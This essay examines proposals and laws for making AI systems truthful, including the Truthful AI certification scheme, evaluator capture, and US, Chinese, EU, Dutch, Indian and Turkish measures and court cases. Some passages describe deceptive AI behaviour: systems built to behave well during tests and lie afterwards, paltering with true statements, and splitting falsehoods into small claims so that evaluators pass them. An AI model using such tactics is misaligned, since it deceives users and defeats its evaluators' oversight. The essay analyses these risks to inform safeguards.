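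### Testing before release and judging afterwards

Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Suppose a system states a negligent falsehood once in 1,000 answers. A certifier who checks 1,000 random answers has a 37% chance of finding none, and would need to check about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Software would have to do much of this checking.

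A dishonest developer could also build a system that behaves well during tests and lies later, much as Volkswagen designed cars to cheat on emissions tests. Adjudicators would make this harder because they would see real conversations. But they could catch a lie only if someone had kept a record and, usually, a user had noticed a problem.

Users could do some checking themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an independent auditor would consider the last few answers misleading. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification". A system that had misled a user with true statements would have to admit it, refuse to answer, or state a plain falsehood that an adjudicator could punish.

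All of this requires evaluators who understand a subject at least as well as the system does. Evaluators who know less must either penalise claims they can't check or let the system lie freely. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought that human experts could outperform AI on almost every question, but expected this to change. They suggested that evaluators could then get help from other AI systems, including through debate.

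### Contestable claims and caveats

Evans and colleagues suggest that when evaluators can't settle a question, they should penalise overconfidence instead. For example, a chatbot that flatly denied that a high minimum wage reduces employment would break the rule. It could say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, as long as it added that many people read the evidence differently.

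They would extend this freedom even to questions that evaluators consider settled. A chatbot could say that the earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They expected users to avoid chatbots that hedged everything, which would give developers a reason to save caveats for claims that need them.

The caveat rule partly answers the fallibility argument. In 1970 evaluators would probably have judged it very unlikely that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, and an AI system trained on the medical journals of the time would have given the same assessment. A chatbot that made the claim without a caveat would have committed a negligent falsehood, even though the claim was true. It could have kept the idea in circulation by adding that nearly all specialists rejected it, but few patients would then have acted on it.

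The rule also gives a captured evaluator a less obvious way to interfere than banning the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. It could declare the question open, as the CDC did in November 2025, and penalise any chatbot that answered without a caveat.

### Capture, ossification and spillover

Evans and colleagues took the comparison with Orwell's Ministry of Truth seriously. In one scenario they describe, politicians appoint sympathetic judges, who make biased rulings. Later judges follow those rulings as precedents, or use AI systems that earlier judges certified as truthful. The bias could then last long after the politicians had gone, and an honest mistake could become entrenched in the same way.

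They also worried that people might come under pressure to have a certified AI assistant confirm whatever they say, and that a rule written for machines would then limit what people can credibly claim.

Among other safeguards, they propose basing rulings on evidence instead of precedent, and marking many rulings as provisional so that evaluators keep reviewing them. If a system were barred from expressing an opinion whatever caveats it attached, they would treat that as a sign that the standard was going wrong. They also suggest having several evaluators, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, but acknowledge that having more evaluators raises the chance that somebody captures at least one.

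Critics of the proposal think this understates the danger, because they believe interested groups have already captured most influential evaluators to some degree. What several evaluators can achieve depends heavily on which view is right. Suppose there are five, each with the same independent chance of capture.

| Chance of capture for each body | At least one captured | Most captured | At least one free |
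|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | Over 99% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 84% | 83% |

People can safely follow the majority of the five bodies if capture is uncommon. If capture is common, most of the bodies will usually be captured, and having five helps only people who can tell which ones are still free. Real bodies would also be less independent of one another than assumed here, since one government or political movement could influence several.

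Decentralising the work may not help either. Critics pointed out that prediction markets and open-source software projects depend on quick feedback, and nobody gets quick feedback on questions such as why one social group earns more than another. People have long accused Wikipedia and universities of political bias on such questions.

Owain Evans replied that capture is a matter of degree, and that most questions people ask have little to do with politics. They want to know, for example, whether a doctor specialises in their illness or whether they will regret renting a flat. An evaluator would have to be extremely biased to distort the answers to such questions, and a standard could reduce the many mistakes AI systems make on them.

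The critics answered that training a system to satisfy even a slightly biased evaluator may no longer train it to be truthful, so its errors could spread unpredictably to other subjects. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues supports part of this, because a system that learns to predict what its evaluator will accept also learns the evaluator's mistakes. The theorem doesn't show that a bias about immigration would affect advice about flats. Evans's reply is convincing for a standard limited to everyday facts, but much weaker for one that covers politics.

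### Trusting a certificate

Without any standard, people might learn from experience that chatbots often talk nonsense, and stop believing them. One objection to *Truthful AI* is that certification would remove this protection, because prestigious bodies would certify AI systems that repeated the accepted line, and people would trust those systems more, even where the line was false.

The reply was that standards could be voluntary, and people could choose among competing evaluators. But people might choose the evaluator that shares their politics, as many seem to do with chatbots, and each camp would then have its own certified version of the truth. That is probably better than one compulsory certificate, but it would do little to correct anyone's errors.

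Critics also objected that people disagree about what is controversial. A partisan may regard the other side's view as bad faith or hate speech, and refuse to accept it even with a caveat. Critics cited fact-checkers, who can favour one politician by reading their exaggerations loosely and a rival's literally. Defenders of the proposal replied that evaluators could follow more precise rules about wording, and that people should compare evaluators' whole record with the alternatives instead of judging them on a few bad rulings. That is the right test of accuracy, but evaluators would still have to decide which questions are open, and a few of those decisions could matter more than thousands of rulings on minor questions.

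### Misleading people with acceptable statements

A system can pass a test for false statements and still deceive people. The paltering (misleading people with true statements) that Liang and colleagues found in their shopping assistant would be hard to catch by checking one statement at a time. If a standard blocks 95% of the ways a system could mislead its users, the system may use the other 5% more often, and users who trust its certificate may be less alert to them.

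An AI can also get a falsehood past an evaluator by dividing it into smaller claims. Suppose a misleading story consists of four independent claims, each 80% likely to be true. An evaluator might approve each claim, although the chance that all four are true is only 41%.

Even a caveat can mislead. If a system that usually gives knowledgeable answers about medicine answers that it has no idea whether a treatment works, a patient may take that as a bad sign. Users may also shorten answers with software that removes the caveats.

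Critics also objected to basing penalties on how false a statement is instead of how much harm it does. Suppose a chatbot that should tell patients to take 4 tablets a day sometimes says 5,000 and sometimes says 8. The 5,000 error is worse for anyone who believes it, but hardly anyone does, so suppose the two errors do equal harm on average. Suppose too that the 5,000 error carries four times the penalty, and that the developer can halve the rate of one error only by doubling the rate of the other.

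The lowest total the developer can achieve is 2 errors per 1,000 answers, with the absurd error and the plausible one each occurring once. But its penalty is smallest when it cuts the absurd error to 0.5 per 1,000 and lets the plausible one rise to 2. Following that incentive raises the total to 2.5, so patients suffer 25% more harm.

Evans and colleagues knew that their standard was narrow. They also wanted AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but thought that goal was too vague to enforce. They hoped that follow-up questions would expose much of the remaining deception, but this depends on users thinking to ask them. The critics suggested that certifiers demonstrate the worst deceptions that still pass their tests. This would be a useful addition, because people would learn what a certificate doesn't cover.

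### Beliefs that feed on themselves

AI could harden mistaken beliefs even if nobody set a standard. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues called this the lock-in hypothesis in 2025. Models learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them to users, whose beliefs become firmer. Users then write more text, which developers use to train the next models.

Qiu and colleagues simulated this loop and also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and it stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but the drops could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users or because people used them for different tasks. Lower diversity also doesn't show that people's beliefs became less accurate.

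Given the research, the safeguard against precedent seems more important but less likely to be enough. An evaluator who ignored every past ruling could still consult experts, journals and AI systems that earlier models had influenced.

### A legal duty for developers

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worried less about strategic lies than about what they call careless speech, meaning confident answers that contain small errors, oversimplifications or bias. Each answer may do little harm, but together they could gradually make public knowledge poorer and more uniform. A chatbot that always gave the same neat account of minimum wages would be an example, even if most of its sentences were accurate.

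Wachter and colleagues found no general duty to tell the truth in European Union law, only limited duties for particular sectors and professions. They thought the duties of archives and libraries were the most promising of those connected with free expression to extend to general-purpose chatbots, because people also use chatbots to look up facts. Another model was a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

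The proposed duty would require developers to reduce careless speech and draw on varied and representative sources. According to the University of Oxford (2024), they would also have to be open about their training data and their models' limits, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers. A regulator could check much of this without ruling on individual claims, which makes the duty safer than having officials decide what is true.

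But the duty would also require developers to align their models with "ground truth", and someone has to decide what that is. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide this work, and Wachter told the university that she hoped for "public governance of truth" in language models. Public control would make the arbiter more accountable, but a majority can be wrong about a medical question such as the cause of ulcers, and whoever wins the next election might gain control of the process. The demand for plural sources would limit the damage only if the people in charge continued to respect it.

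In *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, Zhang (2024) asks whether the people who govern AI content should aim at truth at all. He thinks ChatGPT resembles the marketplace of ideas in both its flaws and its objectives. He opposes policies that tolerate no risk of error, because nobody can reach absolute truth. He would have society share the burden of managing errors instead of leaving it all to chatbot companies.

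This is a good argument against punishing every false answer, but Evans and colleagues don't propose that. It doesn't show that truth is the wrong aim, since doctors aim at health even though they can't cure every patient. Sharing the burden is sensible when a chatbot repeats an error that newspapers and textbooks also make, but a developer is usually better placed than its users to fix an error that its own training introduced.

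### Which parts people have tried

Developers and researchers have tried many of the technical measures that Evans and colleagues recommended, including tests such as TruthfulQA, training on human judgements, and retrieval from the web. Outsiders such as DFRLab also examine released chatbots and publish the mistakes they find, much as Evans and colleagues suggested.

The institutions have made less progress. Companies publish their own rules and test scores, but these fall far short of a certificate that an independent body can withdraw. No evaluator appears to judge complaints from the public by the full negligent-falsehood test, which includes a comparison with other AI systems.

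Courts have done something similar in individual cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found the company liable for negligent misrepresentation. It asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not whether a comparable AI system would have avoided the error. Because the airline's own website gave the correct rule, the tribunal didn't have to settle a contestable claim.

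## Governments that require AI to tell the truth

The Canadian tribunal ruled on a single false answer to a passenger. Some governments have set standards for AI answers in general, so officials have to judge which answers are accurate.

### The American purchasing order

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can easily see them. A vendor can therefore meet this principle partly by disclosing its system prompt.

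Few people would object to either principle on its own, but Trump also listed ideas that he thought distorted AI models, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". People dispute whether American institutions are systemically racist, partly because they mean different things by the term, so he took a side while demanding neutrality. His complaint about images was stronger, because Google's Gemini had drawn Vikings and America's founders as people of other races, and their appearance can be checked against historical records.

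*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued in December by the White House budget director, explains how to apply the principles. Each agency judges a model from the vendor's documents, without a set test of truth. These include the usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test scores, and a contact for complaints. The agency may also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government.

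If a vendor refuses to correct a problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget director extends it, but Trump's order has no expiry date.

Hickok (2026) objects that vendors in effect evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. That makes the guidance a weak guarantee of truth, although light paperwork gives officials fewer chances to dictate answers. The standard's vagueness is more worrying. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health department could demand a caveat about vaccines and autism that no other department asks for, and a vendor that wanted contracts with every department would have a reason to add it.

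### A buyer that is also the regulator

The usual defence of the order is that a buyer may set terms. A government has to choose some model for its staff, just as a school has to choose textbooks, and an AI company can sell a different version to everyone else. The company might need only a separate system prompt for federal accounts. Vought's guidance doesn't cover regulation of AI outside government, and Trump wrote in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

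Even some of the administration's opponents accept this defence. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) concedes that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

But the federal government also regulates the whole industry, so companies may follow its preferences even in products it never buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump encouraged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

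On 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued his guidance, Trump signed another order that went well beyond purchasing. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a leaked draft said the country's AI rules "must prioritize truth". The signed text (Federal Register, 2025) omits that phrase but objects to state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". Trump told the Commerce Department to list such laws, the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order does not penalize AI companies.

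Trump's main example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce false results. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model approves exactly those people. If a law stricter than Colorado's required the lender to approve 70 from each group, the lender would have to reject 10 people who would have repaid and approve 10 who would not. Those 20 mistakes in 200 decisions would lower accuracy from 100% to 90%.

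Real models make mistakes, though, and those mistakes can fall mainly on one group. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues supports NCLC's position. American hospitals were using software that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software treated Black patients as healthier than they were. Predicting illness directly reduced the bias and identified sick patients better.

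### Deception without a false answer

Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state AI laws. The agency published a proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. The FTC (2026) argued that a company might be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. The commission can have five members, but Trump had fired its two Democrats in March 2025.

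The FTC reasons that AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate answer their systems can give, so a company that secretly trains its model for a different goal has misled them. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count. The proposal is therefore closer to a rule about honesty than about truthfulness. It would penalise a company for hiding what it trained its model to do, but not for an ordinary error such as a wrong date.

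A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). The more the model's aims departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. The proposal describes how the commission would apply existing law and would not by itself create new legal duties.

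It is hard to oppose FTC action against a company that advertises a neutral chatbot while its engineers have written instructions to favour one party. The agency could prove fraud from the advertisement and the instructions, without ruling on any political question. Without written instructions, fraud is harder to prove. Models give different answers to the same question, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reports that the agency has no test for telling a mistake from deliberate steering. To infer steering from the answers alone, officials would first have to decide what the correct answer was.

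They would also need to know how the model would have answered without interference. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* objects that no neutral version exists, because a model becomes usable only through its developer's choices. This is right about the model as a whole, but it doesn't mean all choices are equally innocent. A developer can compare a model before and after one change, and may have internal messages explaining why it made that change.

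Groups with very different politics asked the FTC to show restraint. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern about state laws but urges it to be cautious in deciding what counts as accurate. ICLE, a research centre that favours light regulation, used Mill's arguments and pointed out that competitors can win over users who dislike a chatbot's slant. It also argued that AI companies already warn users about errors, so they haven't promised customers perfect accuracy. But a warning that answers may be wrong doesn't tell users that the company made some of them wrong on purpose.

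Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argued that a later commission could use the same authority against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety. They also quoted the White House's own policy framework of March 2026, under which Americans should be able to seek redress when agencies try to dictate what AI platforms tell them.

The claim that federal law overrides state law is also doubtful. Colorado revised its law in May 2026, and Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy* reports that AI companies can now be liable for discrimination that results when customers use their products. The FTC says that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception. But ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey federal law too, since a company could change its model's answers and tell its users that it had done so. Comments closed on 31 July, and the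 FTC has not said when it will finish the policy.

### Truth and socialist values in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. They required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. The final version, in force since August 2023, instead requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable.

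It did not soften the political duty in the same way. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that undermines state power, national unity or the country's image. This duty takes priority over truth when the two conflict. An accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would break these rules, but a refusal to discuss them would not.

In China, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under guidance issued by a Chinese standards committee in February 2024, the company prepares a bank of questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. The company also prepares a bank of questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of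 those tested. The model therefore has to discuss approved subjects in an acceptable way and can't simply refuse all questions about politics.

The same guidance describes content as inaccurate if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or "mainstream" understanding. A rule like that could have classed the bacterial theory of ulcers as inaccurate in 1970. The guidance applies this standard mainly to specialised services, such as those providing medical information.

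The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials did some of the testing themselves, giving companies' models batches of questions, many about political topics and President Xi Jinping. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. It can order a provider to correct problems or suspend its service, and other laws allow fines and prosecution. This comes close to the licensing of books that Milton attacked, except that the regulator approves a model that will go on to produce billions of answers.

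The American government has in turn judged Chinese models. In September 2025 a Commerce Department testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The United States is China's rival and so not a neutral judge. But it could only publish the finding, and others can run the models themselves.

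### European duties to manage risk

The European Union has no general rule that a chatbot must tell the truth. Its Digital Services Act instead makes the largest platforms and search engines assess the risks they create, including risks to elections and public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties apply once the European Commission designates a service as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025.

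The Act does not make false statements illegal, so the Commission would have to show that a company managed a risk badly, not that a particular answer was false. Companies must also pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts.

The Commission still influences what counts as a good answer. In its 2024 election guidelines, it recommended that AI-generated information about elections draw on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities. That rule is sound for polling dates and registration deadlines, because the authorities set them, but it would be riskier for vaccines. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading account badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, and did not depend on a ruling about whether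 any post was true.

Before the national election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of voters whose views fitted particular parties and asked which party each voter should choose. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. With one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. The two parties together won about 30% of the vote.

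This is a good test because the regulator could compare each recommendation with the party the profile was built to match, without having to decide which party deserved to win. Matching voters to parties still involves some judgment, such as how much weight to give immigration or housing. The regulator warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice and asked the companies to keep their chatbots from giving it, but it did not order anyone to change an answer.

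### Answers about leaders in India and Turkey

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini accurately reported that some experts had described his policies as fascist. The user complained that Gemini was more cautious about other leaders, a fair objection if it was treating similar questions differently. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, went further and said the answer broke Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem.

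On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after technology companies and investors protested. Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions in India that month. The minister's threat may not have been the cause, because Google had announced the previous December that it planned to restrict such answers worldwide.

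The ministry that would have decided which models were reliable was part of the government Gemini had described. Indian courts can restrain such powers, and in September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule for an official fact-checking unit. But a company that needs permission to launch loses users while it waits for a judgment.

Turkey restricted Grok's posts as insults, without claiming to enforce accuracy. In July 2025 Grok posted vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. A court in Ankara blocked access to about 50 posts at the request of prosecutors, who also opened an investigation. Insulting the president carries up to four years in prison in Turkey. Because the charge was insult, nobody had to establish whether Grok's posts were true. A government with a broad law against insults can therefore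 use it to control a chatbot's answers without a law requiring truth.

### Courts and single false statements

Courts have also dealt with AI falsehoods one at a time, when a person or group complained. One case concerned a checkable claim by Grok's account on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Campact said it relied on donations. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim, with fines of up to €250,000 if it did. The order was provisional, so xAI could still contest it.

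In May 2025 an American judge ruled for OpenAI in a lawsuit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The false statement was not enough to make OpenAI liable, because the journalist had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was negligent or that he had suffered damage.

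| Case | Strongest power | Who decides | Appeal | Independence from the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing order | Cancelling a contract | The agency that buys the model | Contract appeals boards and courts | None |
| FTC proposal | Legal action for deception | The FTC, then judges | Federal courts | Weak at the FTC, strong in court |
| China's rules | Withholding registration or suspending a service | The internet regulator | Limited in practice | None |
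| EU Digital Services Act | Fines | The European Commission | EU courts | Partial, since national governments nominate commissioners |
| Dutch test | Publishing a finding | The data protection authority | Anyone can dispute the finding | Strong |
| India's first advisory | Withholding permission | A ministry | Courts, probably too late for a launch | None |
| Turkey's order | Blocking posts | A judge, at prosecutors' request | Usually another judge of the same kind | Disputed |
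| Hamburg order | Banning one statement | A court | Higher courts | Strong |

The purchasing order gives officials almost no independence from the president, but a rejected vendor can still sell its model to the public. China's regulator is no more independent, and it can keep a model off the market. The European Commission's fines could cost a company far more than a lost contract, but the Commission has to defend them before judges it can't dismiss.

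Every appeal in the table is also available mainly to the company. A correction order like Singapore's leaves the original article up, but when a developer changes its model to satisfy a regulator, users have no original answer to compare with the new one. The company may decide that fighting for one sentence about Modi or vaccines isn't worth the expense, and the people who would have read that sentence can't appeal because they don't know anything has changed.
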